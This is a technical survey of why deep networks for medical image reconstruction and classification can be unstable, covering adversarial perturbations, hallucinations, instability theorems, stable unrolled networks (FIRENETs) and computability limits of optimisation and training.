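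### Failures in classifiers and medical imaging

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-workers showed that changing an image too slightly for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. For example, it might label a cat as a fire truck. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. To find one, an attacker usually calculates how the output responds to each pixel, then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction most likely to cause an error. Researchers later found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images. By late 2020 there were more than 2,500 publications on the subject, according to *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020).

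In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) looked for similar failures in six networks that reconstruct images from MRI or CT measurements. Their program searched for a small change r to an image x that made the network's outputs for Ax and A(x + r) as different as possible. They gave the same measurements to a classical method based on compressed sensing to check that stable reconstruction was possible.

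One of the six was AUTOMAP, which reconstructs low-resolution brain scans from 60 per cent of the usual MRI measurements. Antun and colleagues placed a small heart shape in a brain image and added four perturbations of increasing size to the measurements. The heart faded and then vanished from AUTOMAP's output, while the classical method preserved it. The damaged output resembled ordinary scanner noise, so a doctor might not have recognised it as a failure.

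Other networks failed in different ways. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all the letters and card symbols the team had inserted. Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, kept such symbols but produced false structures after an invisible perturbation. Three of the six networks became less accurate when given more measurements than in training.

Networks can also invent details when nobody is attacking them. Facebook and New York University ran public fastMRI challenges in 2019 and 2020, in which teams reconstructed MRI scans from reduced measurements. The evaluation of the 2020 challenge warned of "hallucinatory features", false details that look realistic, and called them unacceptable. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) shows examples from two networks, a baseline for that challenge and XPDNet. The scans had an eighth and a quarter of the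 usual measurements, with no added noise.

These systems are now old. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) already embedded AUTOMAP in a larger method, ACID, designed to make it stable, and Colbrook, Antun and Hansen reported that their FIRENET withstood such perturbations. Hospitals have since begun to use reconstruction software based on deep learning. But the 2025 *SIAM Review* version of *The Troublesome Kernel* still describes reliability as a major concern, and researchers are still studying the problem. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), for example, examines the fundamental limits and ways to assess hallucinations with mathematical guarantees.

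### A classifier that relies on a fragile clue

The instability theorem concerns networks whose units compute max(0, t), known as ReLU networks, and problems with two classes. The designer fixes the number of layers and the number of units in each layer before training. For certain classification problems and any chosen size ε, Bastounis and colleagues construct distributions of data for which, given enough samples, three things hold with high probability:

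- Some network of the fixed size classifies every training and validation sample correctly.
- Every network of that size gives a wrong answer within a distance ε of some of those samples.
- A network of another size is correct on every sample and everywhere in a small region around each one.

The proof works even in two dimensions, for example on a square divided into vertical stripes that are alternately white and black. The first stripe covers horizontal positions from 1/2 to 1, the next from 1/3 to 1/2, the next from 1/4 to 1/3, and so on. A point's correct class is the colour of its stripe. All samples in white stripes have height 0, and all those in black stripes have height 0.001.

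A very small network can classify every sample, including new ones, by dividing its height by 0.001, which gives 0 for white and 1 for black. But an attacker can change the network's answer for any black sample to "white" by lowering the sample by 0.001, although the point stays in the same black stripe.

A network could instead learn where the stripes are, but a network of fixed size can learn only a limited number of them. Once the attacker has lowered the black samples, all the samples lie on one horizontal line. Along this line, the output of a ReLU network is a zigzag of straight pieces. A hidden layer with N units produces at most N + 1 pieces, and each further layer multiplies this limit by its number of units plus one. On a straight piece, the output can cross from "white" to "black" or back only once. If a piece passes through many stripes, the network is therefore wrong on nearly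 half of them. An accurate network classifies the white samples correctly, since they did not move, so its errors fall on the lowered black ones.

As the dataset grows, samples appear in more stripes, but the maximum number of pieces stays the same. Bastounis and colleagues avoid this limit with a network that ignores height and has four units for each black stripe, so its size has to grow with the dataset.

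### How much data the theorem needs

Let r be the number of training samples, s the number of validation samples, and N₁, …, N_(L−1) the widths of the hidden layers. The theorem requires

r + s ≥ C · max{p⁻³, q^(3/2) · [(N₁ + 1) ⋯ (N_(L−1) + 1)]^(3/2)},

where C is a constant, p is the allowed probability that the conclusions fail, and q is the number of samples that are certain to have a wrong answer nearby. The power 3/2 comes from the way the samples are spread over the stripes. Narrow stripes are rare, so n samples reach only about n^(2/3) different stripes. To reach more stripes than a network has pieces, n must exceed the number of pieces to the power 3/2.

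The table applies this to hidden layers of 1,000 units each, with q = 1. The proof works only if C is at least about 4 million.

| Hidden layers | Samples needed if C were 1 | Samples needed if C is 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 3 × 10¹³ | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 10⁴⁵ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |
| 50 | 10²²⁵ | 4 × 10²³¹ |

A more careful proof could lower the constant, since most of it is there to keep the probability of failure small. But this would not help with deep networks, because each extra layer of 1,000 units multiplies the amount of data required by about 32,000. ImageNet, the standard dataset for image classifiers in the 2010s, has only about 1.3 million training images. The theorem describes small networks with enormous amounts of data, whereas modern networks usually have many units relative to their training data.

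The theorem does not apply to large networks at realistic sample sizes, but those networks may still be unstable. A large network may have enough pieces to follow every stripe in its data, yet training could produce one that relies on height. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no training method can cure the instability while the network's size stays fixed, not even adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the data. This is true at the sample sizes in the theorem, but better training might help at smaller ones.

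The guarantee is weak in two other ways. First, at the minimum sample size, the theorem guarantees only one vulnerable sample among billions, while attacks on ordinary image classifiers often succeed on most images. Second, the region in which the larger network is certain to be correct has a radius of only (Cn)⁻⁴, where n is the larger of r and s divided by p. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units, this is about 10⁻³⁵ or less even if C were 1. By comparison, one brightness level in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The radius is so small because the stripes become extremely narrow. The larger network withstands the attack on height, but the theorem does not show that a network can be stable against changes of realistic size in every direction.

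Other theorems may apply more closely to real image classifiers. Ivan Tyukin, Desmond Higham and Alexander Gorban, and separately Ali Shafahi and co-workers, showed that instability can increase with the number of input dimensions. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of dimensions, compared with two for the striped square.

### Details that a scanner cannot see

Image reconstruction has a simpler source of instability. The kernel of a measurement matrix A is the set of all x for which Ax = 0. Adding such an x to an image does not change the measurements, so the scanner cannot detect it. A 256 × 256 pixel MRI scan that uses a quarter of the usual measurements has 65,536 unknowns and 16,384 measurements, so the kernel has at least 49,152 dimensions.

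Gottschling and colleagues prove that a method is unstable if it recovers two different images whose measurements are nearly identical. Suppose a scanner records only x₁ + 0.999x₂ for an image with two pixels. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the measurements 1 and 0.999. A method that recovers both must change its output by 1.41 when its input changes by 0.001, so noise of that size can make it return the wrong image. A stable method could return (0.5, 0.5) for both measurements, but its error would be 0.71 for each image.

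The general proof is just as short. Suppose a method recovers images x and x′ with errors below η, and their measurements differ by at most η. The two outputs must be at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, so the output changes at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η

times as much as the input. The better the method recovers both images, the less stable it is. This holds for every reconstruction method, including classical ones, and for a computer with unlimited time and exact arithmetic. Classical methods can avoid the problem if the images are sparse and the scanner gives clearly different measurements for any two sparse images that differ substantially.

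A stable method can also hallucinate. Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to recover a brain image to which they had added a Mickey Mouse figure and a thumb. They designed the figure to lie in the kernel, so the measurements were the same with and without it, while the thumb clearly changed them. When they gave the network measurements of the plain brain, it drew the figure but not the thumb, because nothing in the measurements showed whether the figure was present. A small tumour in a training image could cause the same error if it had little effect on the measurements.

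Testing on more images cannot fully exclude such errors. For any finite set of images that a network recovers well, Gottschling and colleagues construct larger collections that include the set and on which the network hallucinates with high probability. But they design these collections to cause hallucinations, and the theorem does not show that images of a hospital's patients resemble such a collection.

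They also argue that bad perturbations are "not rare events". Their theorem shows that random noise has a positive probability of causing a failure, but this probability may be tiny. It can be close to 1 for Gaussian noise with a suitably chosen mean, but that mean may itself be a harmful perturbation. In their AUTOMAP experiment, they based the mean on the worst perturbations they had found for a different image. The result shows that perturbations close enough to a harmful one are also harmful, but not that ordinary noise often causes failures.

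### Are trained networks less robust than classical methods?

Genzel and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about networks. They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation, the classical variant of basis pursuit and Lasso for images with uniform areas. They computed worst-case perturbations for both the networks and the classical method, whereas Antun and colleagues computed them only for the networks. This is a fairer comparison, because a perturbation designed to harm one method may not harm another.

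The tests ranged from artificial signals and handwritten digits to knee scans from the fastMRI dataset. For the knee scans, the networks trained on about 17,000 images and received 17 per cent of the full measurements. In every test, Genzel and colleagues found networks that were at least as robust as the classical method. On the knee scans, the networks were more accurate than the classical method even without noise. Under large perturbations, the classical method blurred fine details, while the networks produced sharp images with some false vessel-like structures in the fat around the knee.

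Some of the apparent hallucinations came from the perturbed measurements rather than the networks. In a test with pictures of ellipses, strong perturbations caused a network called ItNet to produce extra ellipses. When Genzel and colleagues applied the classical method to the same perturbed measurements, it produced them too. The perturbations had added evidence of false ellipses to the measurements, so both methods reconstructed them.

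Adding noise during training can make a network more stable. Genzel and colleagues trained two copies of ItNet on handwritten digits, adding random noise to the measurements for only one of them. At about 15 per cent adversarial noise, the error of the copy trained without noise rose sharply, while the other copy remained much more stable. Genzel and colleagues suspect that a lack of noise in training caused some of the earlier failures. That cannot fully explain AUTOMAP's failures, because Antun and colleagues state that its training data included noise, though perhaps too little.

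The two groups now disagree less than their first papers suggest. In 2019 Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods". Gottschling and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later claimed only that such methods "may suffer" from instability. They accept that classical methods can also fail under worst-case noise, though arguably less dramatically, and they cite other studies in which classical methods held up well. Genzel and colleagues do not claim that every network is stable.

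Gottschling and colleagues also trained three copies of ItNet, one with no noise, one with a little and one with a lot. The more noise a copy was trained with, the more stable it was and the less accurate it was on clean measurements. This fits the kernel argument, which rules out only the combination of stability and very high accuracy on images that the scanner can barely distinguish. The robust networks of Genzel and colleagues may not recover the differences between such images.

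Other researchers' work suggests the same. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) acknowledges that networks often fail to combine high accuracy with stability when the noise is very small, but shows that they can be very robust to larger noise. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues, in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, analyse the trade-off between accuracy and stability for imaging problems that have enough measurements but still amplify noise.

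### Which explanation fits which failure?

Three different obstacles can prevent a network from being both accurate and stable, and each has a different remedy.

| Obstacle | What is lacking | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-computability | Digits of the input | Inputs at a known distance from any tie |
| Limited architecture | Units in the network | A larger network |
| Missing information | Measurements that distinguish the images | More measurements, or reliable knowledge about the images |

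Of the possible causes of the observed failures, non-computability has the least evidence. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's theorem on training concerns accuracy, not stability. Gazdag and Hansen proved that attempts to compute a stable network can produce an unstable one, but nobody has shown that this happened in AUTOMAP or in an image classifier. A digital photograph is a finite list of whole numbers, which a computer reads exactly, so inexact input cannot explain why a classifier labels a cat as a fire truck.

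Missing information is a plausible explanation for many of the failures in medical imaging, especially false details in scans with few measurements. It does not explain the error on the cat image, because a person can recognise the cat from the same pixels. A limited architecture could contribute to instability in a small network with a huge dataset, but the theorem does not establish that it is the cause in a deep network at realistic sample sizes.

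The experiment with two copies of ItNet suggests that training is another cause of instability, because the copies differed only in the noise added during training. Missing information limits how accurate a stable network can be, but training determines how close a particular network comes to that limit.

Something similar may happen in classifiers. Ordinary training rewards any clue that predicts the labels and does not favour robust clues over fragile ones. In the striped square, a network can learn to rely on height from a few hundred samples, far fewer than the theorem requires. Bastounis and colleagues identify reliance on fragile clues as the root cause of the instability, and this part of their explanation does not depend on the network being too small.

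## When can accurate and stable networks be computed?

Compressed sensing avoids the conflict between accuracy and stability by considering only images that are nearly sparse and measurements that clearly distinguish any two sparse images. Under these conditions, Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that computes accurate and stable networks, although no algorithm can solve the same optimisation problems in general.

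### Sparsity in levels

A vector is s-sparse if it has at most s nonzero entries. Few images are sparse, because most of their pixels are not black, but many become nearly sparse after a wavelet transform. The simplest wavelet transform, the Haar transform, replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their sum and difference, both divided by √2, then repeatedly does the same to the sums. The differences are 0 in uniform areas, so large differences mark edges.

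The resulting coefficients fall into levels, from coarse shapes to fine details. Images usually have a higher share of large coefficients at the coarse levels than at the fine ones. Colbrook and colleagues therefore limit the number of non-zero coefficients in each level separately, with limits s₁, …, s_r. A vector that respects all the limits is sparse in levels. Real images only come close to this, and σ(x) measures the distance from x to the nearest vector that is sparse in levels, as a sum of absolute differences with a weight for each level.

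### The robust null space property

A matrix A has the robust null space property of order s if, for every vector v and every set S of at most s positions,

‖v_S‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√s)·‖v_R‖₁ + τ·‖Av‖₂.

Here v_S contains the entries of v at the positions in S, and v_R contains the remaining entries. The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1, and τ is positive. If v is a change to the image that the measurements cannot detect, Av is 0 and the last term vanishes. The inequality then limits how much of the change can be concentrated in s entries, and a smaller ρ makes this limit stricter. If τ is small, a change concentrated in s entries must have a large effect on the measurements. The factor √s compensates for the different ways of measuring size on the two sides. The version for sparsity in levels uses only sets S that respect the limit for each level, and includes the weights.

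For example, suppose a device measures the differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃ between three pixels. It cannot detect a change that adds the same number t to all three. Each entry of this change is half the sum of the other two, so the property holds for s = 1 with ρ = 1/2 and τ = 1.12. If the true image is (1, 0, 0), every image with the same measurements has the form (1 + t, t, t). The absolute values of such an image's entries add up to at least 1 + |t|, and its distance from the true image is √3·|t|. If the sum is within 0.01 of its minimum, which is 1, the image is within 0.018 of the true one.

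The property fails for every δ in the kitchen problem, where a menu can cost nearly the minimum and still be far from the minimiser. Changing the menu in the direction (1 − δ, −1) does not affect the total protein, and one entry of this change is always at least as large as the other in absolute value.

The property also implies that the distance between any two sparse vectors is at most a constant times the distance between their measurements. In the example with three pixels, the images (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have measurements (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which are 2.24 apart. The earlier argument that accurate methods are unstable therefore does not apply to sparse images.

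Inexact input does little harm either, because the property still holds, with slightly worse constants, when the error in A is small enough. An algorithm given ρ and τ can calculate how many digits of A to read, which was impossible in the kitchen problem.

### An optimisation method written as a network

Colbrook and colleagues call their networks FIRENETs, for "fast iterative restarted networks". They start from a standard iterative method for square-root Lasso. The method keeps a current image x and an auxiliary vector u with one entry per measurement. Each iteration has two steps:

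1. Subtract a multiple of A*u from x, where A* is the conjugate transpose of A. Then move every entry towards 0 by a fixed amount, and set entries smaller than that amount to 0.
2. Add a multiple of A(2x′ − x) − y to u, where x′ is the new image and x the old one. If u is now longer than 1, shorten it to length 1.

Both steps multiply by a fixed matrix, add a term that depends on the measurements and apply a simple non-linear function. A network layer does the same, so one can write any number of iterations as a network, a technique called unrolling. The weights come from the scanner's matrix and the chosen step sizes, so computing a FIRENET requires no training images. A FIRENET resembles a classical solver more than a network trained on examples.

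### Why restarting helps

The basic method converges slowly. After p iterations, the objective value of its output exceeds that of the true image by at most an amount proportional to 1/p. This bounds only the objective value, not the distance from the minimiser, so the many known convergence rates for such solvers are compatible with the impossibility theorems.

The null space property turns the bound on the objective function into a bound on the distance to the true image. Let d be this distance for the starting guess. With suitable scaling, the distance after p iterations is at most c·d/p, where c is a constant, plus a small term for noise and imperfect sparsity. If c is 10, 28 iterations reduce the distance by a factor of more than e (about 2.72). A FIRENET then restarts the method from the resulting image, and the next 28 iterations reduce the distance by the same factor again.

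If d is 1, then 14 rounds, or 392 iterations, bring the error below one millionth, apart from the small term. Without restarts, the same bound would require ten million iterations. In general, the number of layers needed for an error ε grows only like log(1/ε).

Each restart also divides the measurements and the current image by a number proportional to the expected remaining error, then multiplies the result by that number. Without this rescaling, the bound would contain a term that does not shrink as the image improves.

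A reduction by a factor of e per round is the most efficient choice. A larger reduction requires more iterations in each round, and a smaller one requires more rounds.

### The error bound

Let φₙ(y) be the output of a FIRENET with n rounds. For an image x with measurements y, the theorem states that

‖φₙ(y) − x‖₂ ≤ (2C₁/√ξ)·σ(x) + 2C₂·‖Ax − y‖₂ + C₂·t·(1 + υ)/(1 − υ) + C₂·b·υⁿ.

The four terms have different causes:

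- The first comes from imperfect sparsity. The number ξ depends on the limits and weights for the levels.
- The second comes from noise in the measurements.
- The third depends on t, an upper limit on noise and imperfect sparsity combined, which the user sets in advance.
- The fourth is the error that remains because the network has only n rounds. The number b is an upper limit on the length of y, and υ is the factor by which each round multiplies the error, ideally 1/e.

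The constants C₁ and C₂ grow without limit as ρ approaches 1, and C₂ is also proportional to τ. Adding layers reduces only the last term.

For suitable random sampling in MRI, Colbrook and colleagues obtain ρ = 1/2 and τ = √2. With the weights they recommend and a 256 × 256 image, which has eight levels, C₂ is about 55. Even if the image is exactly sparse in levels, the bound allows an error of about 350 times the noise. The theorem guarantees that the error shrinks in proportion to the noise, but at a noise level of 2 per cent, for example, the bound is too large to ensure a usable picture.

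### Tests on images

The networks performed much better than this bound. Colbrook's lecture slides, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, show reconstructions from 15 per cent of the usual measurements with 2 per cent random noise. The error fell exponentially with the number of layers, then levelled off at the error of the square-root Lasso minimiser itself, so further layers could not have improved the reconstructions.

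Colbrook and colleagues also searched for worst-case perturbations specific to a FIRENET, using the brain image and measurements on which AUTOMAP had failed. They tuned this search much more carefully than the one for AUTOMAP, and the perturbations it found were at least as large as those that had ruined AUTOMAP's output. The FIRENET's reconstruction remained stable, with an error at most of the same order as the perturbation. Such a search can miss the worst case, but the theorem covers every perturbation if its conditions hold.

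A FIRENET can also repair the output of another network. In one experiment, the team used AUTOMAP's damaged brain image as the starting guess for a FIRENET with 25 layers, which also received the measurements. The combined network produced a good image and remained stable when the team searched for a new perturbation designed to harm it.

The restarts probably explain this result. Each round reduces the influence of the starting guess, so after five rounds little of AUTOMAP's error should remain, but little of what it learned from its training images may remain either.

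The ACID method, which also combines a trained network with compressed sensing, relies on similar assumptions. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* argues that ACID converges to the true image, apart from the effects of noise and undetectable details, if the measurements have a null space property or a related one. The paper also assumes a bound on the trained network's error, and calls its convergence analysis "not rigorous".

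### How much accuracy basis pursuit loses

The null space property does not remove the computational barrier completely for basis pursuit, but it confines the barrier to errors of about the same size as the noise tolerance η. For sparse signals and matrices with the property, Bastounis and colleagues prove that the accuracy threshold lies between

η/2 and (16τ/(1 − ρ))·η.

No algorithm can guarantee an error below the lower limit, and no randomised algorithm can do so with probability above 1/2. This holds even if the measurements contain no noise, as long as η is positive. If the allowed error is above the upper limit, an algorithm can find a minimiser to within that error in polynomial time. If η is 0 and the measurements come from an exactly sparse signal, an algorithm can compute any number of digits of a minimiser in polynomial time.

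The barrier remains for positive η because minimisers for nearly identical inputs can still be about η apart, even though the property keeps them all close to the true signal. A jump like the one in the kitchen problem can therefore occur on this small scale.

The table shows the result for η = 0.000001, ρ = 1/2 and τ = 11.

| Error allowed | Correct digits | Can an algorithm guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
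| Below 0.0000005 | 7 or more | No |
| From 0.0000005 to 0.00035 | 4 to 6 | The theorem does not settle this |
| Above 0.00035 | 3 or fewer | Yes, in polynomial time |

If a scanner measures a pixel's brightness directly as 0.5, with an error of up to 0.000001, the true brightness may be anywhere from 0.499999 to 0.500001. Even an exact minimiser could not narrow this range, so an unavoidable error of half a millionth in computing the minimiser matters little to the user. Bastounis and colleagues call such a limit "perfectly acceptable", because the usual error bounds for sparse recovery are also proportional to η.

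The theorem requires ρ to be above 1/3 and τ to be above 10, so the constant in front of η in the upper limit is always greater than 240. The two limits depend on η in the same way, but they are far apart for any given η. The argument assumes that the user wants the true signal. A tiny error could still mislead someone who wants to know exactly which entries of the minimiser are zero.

### The trade-off between stability and accuracy

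A network that always returns a black image is stable but useless. Colbrook and colleagues demonstrated a less obvious version of this problem with two U-nets, a standard type of network for image processing. They trained both to reconstruct pictures of ellipses from 15 per cent of the usual measurements, adding random noise to the measurements for only one. They compared both with a FIRENET, using worst-case perturbations and a small added detail, the words "Can u see it?".

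| Network | Under worst-case perturbations | The added words |
|---|---|---|
| U-net trained without noise | Unstable | Visible |
| U-net trained with noise | Stable | Almost completely washed out |
| FIRENET | Stable | Visible |

The words were not in the training images. The U-net trained with noise had probably learned to remove small departures from a picture of ellipses, which helps against noise but also erases real details. A small tumour could disappear from a medical scan in the same way, and testing only for stability would not reveal the problem.

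The FIRENET did well on both tests because the picture, including the words, was nearly sparse in wavelets. It is still subject to the trade-off for other images. In the example with three pixels, the image (1, 1, 0) has the same measurements as (0, 0, −1), because the two differ by 1 in every pixel. A method that minimises the sum of absolute values returns (0, 0, −1). This answer is stable but wrong, because the true image has two non-zero pixels and the measurements are adequate only for images with one.

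Sparsity in wavelets is a broader assumption than similarity to a set of ellipses, but it is still an assumption about the images. The best balance between stability and accuracy depends on which images occur and how much error the user can tolerate. Colbrook lists how to find this balance as an open question.

### Where the conditions hold

Colbrook and colleagues prove that the null space property holds with high probability if the scanner samples frequencies at random and takes enough measurements from each frequency band. The number needed from each band depends on the sparsity limits for the levels. The total is roughly s₁ + … + s_r times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of pixels. Real scanners usually read frequencies along lines or curves, so they do not match this scheme exactly.

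The logarithmic factor can also be large, exceeding 1,000 for a 256 × 256 image. Unless the theorem's unspecified constant is very small, an image with only 100 non-zero coefficients would need more measurements than it has pixels. The theorem describes how the number of measurements should grow, but its guarantee does not cover the scans in the experiments.

Checking a particular matrix is difficult too, because Andreas Tillmann and Marc Pfetsch proved that computing the best constant in the null space property is NP-hard. If ρ and τ are unknown, one can run FIRENETs with many values and keep the result with the lowest objective value. In 2025 Ben Adcock, Colbrook and Maksym Neyra-Nesterenko published a restart scheme that does not need such parameters in advance.

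The same approach works for some problems other than recovering sparse images. *WARPd* (Colbrook, 2021) replaces the null space property with a more general inequality, in which the distance between a candidate and the true signal is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: the candidate's excess cost, a multiple of the amount by which it violates the constraint, and a small error term. Restarting then gives exponential convergence until the error is about the size of the last term.

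This inequality holds for total-variation minimisation with suitable measurements, and for recovering a matrix of low rank, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns. Colbrook proves only a local version, for particular matrices, when the task is to fill in missing entries of a low-rank matrix. The resulting networks need more layers for low-rank problems because each iteration includes a matrix decomposition, which is itself computed iteratively.

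All these problems have a known measurement process and a precise description of the signals to recover. General tasks such as answering questions in ordinary language have neither, and nobody has found a comparable condition for them. However, the null space property is sufficient but not necessary, so an accurate and stable network may still be computable without it.

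## Do the barriers depend on the model of computation?

The impossibility theorems for optimisation and training assume that an algorithm can read its input to any accuracy but never exactly. Many of these barriers would disappear on a machine that stored exact real numbers. They also disappear, for a different reason, when every number in the problem has a fixed number of digits. But neither change helps if nobody knows the exact input, because the computer then solves a slightly different problem.

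### Computable functions are continuous

Computable analysis, the theory of computation with real numbers, has dealt with this type of barrier for decades. One of its basic theorems is that every function computable from inexact input is continuous. To return f(x) with an error of at most 0.01, an algorithm reads finitely many digits of x and stops. It can read the same digits for any number close enough to x and would then return the same output, so the value of f at that number must be within 0.02 of f(x).

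Therefore, no algorithm can decide for every real number x whether x = 0, or compute any other function that jumps. On this view, the kitchen problem is non-computable because its minimiser jumps from one food to the other. A sceptic could regard the theorems of Bastounis and colleagues as an old result applied to new problems.

This is partly right, because their lower bounds start from the same argument. But continuity alone does not determine how many digits an algorithm can still get right, whether it can find them in polynomial time, or the limits of 1/2 and 2/3 for randomised algorithms. Bastounis and colleagues also had to construct classes in which the jump occurs even though several standard condition numbers stay small. These details are the new contribution, rather than the discovery that minimisers can be non-computable.

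### Weihrauch degrees and the SCI

Computable analysis also ranks non-computable problems, using Weihrauch reducibility. A problem f is Weihrauch reducible to a problem g if an algorithm can turn any input for f into an input for g, obtain one solution to g, and use it together with the original input to solve f. Two problems have the same Weihrauch degree if each reduces to the other. In the kitchen example, finding a minimiser reduces to computing a correct exit flag, but not the other way round, so computing the flag has a higher degree.

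Taking a limit is a problem of this kind, with a convergent sequence as the input and its limit as the solution. Sorg defines the Weihrauch–SCI rank of a problem as the smallest number of successive limits to which it reduces. The rank is the same under every standard encoding of real numbers.

This rank can be infinite even when the original index is 0. Sorg's example uses a set of complex numbers that is not Borel, meaning that one cannot build it from discs by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Deciding whether a number z belongs to the set has index 0 for general algorithms, because they may read z exactly and apply any function to it. But the problem's Weihrauch–SCI rank is infinite, because finitely many limits of computable functions can only produce Borel sets.

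Sorg also finds gaps in the definition of arithmetic algorithms, which are supposed to use only arithmetic and comparisons. The usual definition does not specify a machine, how to compare complex numbers, or what it means to output an object such as a set. Sorg fills these gaps by using a BSS machine (the exact-arithmetic machine of Blum, Shub and Smale) and a fixed code for each possible output.

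Sorg proposes an intermediate hierarchy that restricts what general algorithms may do with their readings. One version allows only continuous functions, and another allows all Borel functions. A stricter rule can increase the number of limits a problem needs. For example, no finite number of limits can solve the problem of the non-Borel set if only Borel functions are allowed.

None of this weakens the impossibility theorems, because lower bounds for general algorithms apply to every machine. The gaps matter only for positive results.

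### Machines that store exact real numbers

In *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) ask whether the barriers come from the problems or from the machines. They seek one algorithm that solves every underdetermined inverse problem of a given size. Given the measurement matrix A and the measurements y, the algorithm must return a minimiser for basis pursuit or Lasso.

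A simpler task of the same kind is to compute the pseudoinverse of a matrix, which gives a least-squares solution. The pseudoinverse of a single number a is 1/a if a is not 0, and 0 if a = 0. A BSS machine receives a exactly, so it can test whether a is 0 and divide if it is not. An algorithm that reads the digits of a one at a time, and has read only zeros so far, cannot determine whether the answer is 0 or a huge number.

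For the optimisation problems, Boche and colleagues use Alfred Tarski's method for removing phrases such as "there is" and "for every" from statements about polynomials. For example, "there is a real number x with x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. A BSS machine can carry out the method with arithmetic and comparisons, and use it to find a minimiser of a polynomial under polynomial constraints. This shows that an algorithm exists, but the method is too slow for many applications.

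This gives a single solver for all real-valued problems of a given size. MRI, however, uses complex numbers, and for complex-valued problems BSS machines share some of the limits of Turing machines. This is probably because the absolute value of a + bi is √(a² + b²), and a BSS machine cannot compute every square root exactly in finitely many arithmetic operations. Boche and colleagues show that a BSS machine, unlike a Turing machine, can solve a modified, approximate version of the complex problem.

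Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) study Turing machines in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* and allow only computable numbers as inputs. This answers the objection that the impossibility theorems might depend on numbers that no program could produce. The barrier remains for basis pursuit and Lasso when their relaxation parameters are small. It holds even for Banach–Mazur computability, the weakest common definition, which requires only that computable sequences of inputs give computable sequences of answers.

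The table compares the results for real-valued problems of a given size. Bastounis et al. and Colbrook et al. proved the result in the last row.

| Machine | What it receives | Can one algorithm solve all the problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | Approximations to computable numbers | No |
| BSS machine | Exact real numbers | Yes |
| BSS machine | Approximations to real numbers | No |

The two rows for BSS machines differ only in the input, so inexact input causes the barrier. Boche and colleagues object that approximate input takes away the "core strength" of a BSS machine, its ability to process real numbers without error. They suggest that neuromorphic hardware, which computes partly with voltages and currents, might one day overcome the limits of digital computers. However, they acknowledge that nobody knows whether a BSS machine can be built.

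Noise makes this unlikely for the problems in question. In the kitchen example with δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a voltage would have to represent 1 − δ with an error below one part in 10³⁰. Even a machine with exact arithmetic would receive a scanner's measurements with some error, so it could choose the wrong side of a tie.

### When exact input makes no difference

Exact input can reduce the number of limits a problem needs from one to none, but it does not reduce the number for problems that need two or more. *A topological view on algebraic computation models* (Neumann and Pauly, 2016) proves that if a problem's index is 2 or more in either computable analysis or the BSS model, the index is the same in both.

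To see why one limit can replace exact input, suppose a BSS program tests whether a number is 0. An algorithm with inexact input can assume that it is, continue, and restart with the right sign if a later reading shows that the number is not 0. The BSS program makes finitely many tests before it halts, so the algorithm restarts only finitely many times. Its outputs therefore converge to the right answer, although in general nobody can tell which restart was the last.

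The survey *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis* (2017) uses a Weihrauch reduction to express the same limit. Every function a BSS machine computes reduces to finding a whole number missing from an infinite list. An algorithm that reads the list one entry at a time can always output the smallest number that has not yet appeared. If some number is missing, the algorithm changes its answer only finitely many times.

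The barriers for linear programming, sparse regression and training neural networks depend on inexact input, but those for the spectra of infinite matrices do not, because their proofs allow an algorithm to read any matrix entry exactly.

### Classification and training over the reals

Digital computers store neither exact real numbers nor approximations of unlimited accuracy. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2025), Boche, Fojtik and colleagues therefore compare two versions of the same tasks, one with real numbers and one with numbers rounded to a fixed number of digits.

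Classifying real numbers can be impossible because the answer is one of finitely many classes, and a continuous function can change class only across a gap in its inputs. If every input lies between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, an algorithm can compare it with 1.5 and return the right class. If inputs can be any number from 0 to 3, and those between 1 and 2 belong to a third class, "neither", no algorithm can classify every input correctly.

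Boche and colleagues also state that a classifier is never computable if two of its classes are at distance 0 from each other. This is too broad under their own definition. The positive and negative numbers are at distance 0, but an algorithm can separate them if 0 is not a possible input, just as it can solve the kitchen problem if δ = 0 is excluded.

The obstacle is usually in the last step of a neural classifier. The network computes continuous scores, which an algorithm can approximate to any accuracy. Only the step from a score to a class, such as "cat if the score is at least 0.5", is discontinuous. A program that reports the score avoids the problem, but the user must then decide how to classify an input whose score is too close to 0.5 to tell which side it is on.

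Boche and colleagues prove a different limit, which applies to training. For a fixed architecture, no algorithm can recover every network from examples of its inputs and outputs, no matter which examples it receives. This holds even if the algorithm may return any weights that give the same function. For any number ε and any learning algorithm, there is a network for which the algorithm's weights are always more than ε away from every correct set of weights.

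For example, three units of the form max(0, t) can make a tent-shaped function of height 0.001 whose sides have slopes of 1,000 and −1,000. Its values all lie between 0 and 0.001, but a network needs some large weights to produce such steep slopes. Lower and steeper tents need still larger weights, while the examples stay within the same bounded region. A learning algorithm that depends continuously on its data cannot produce arbitrarily large weights from such examples.

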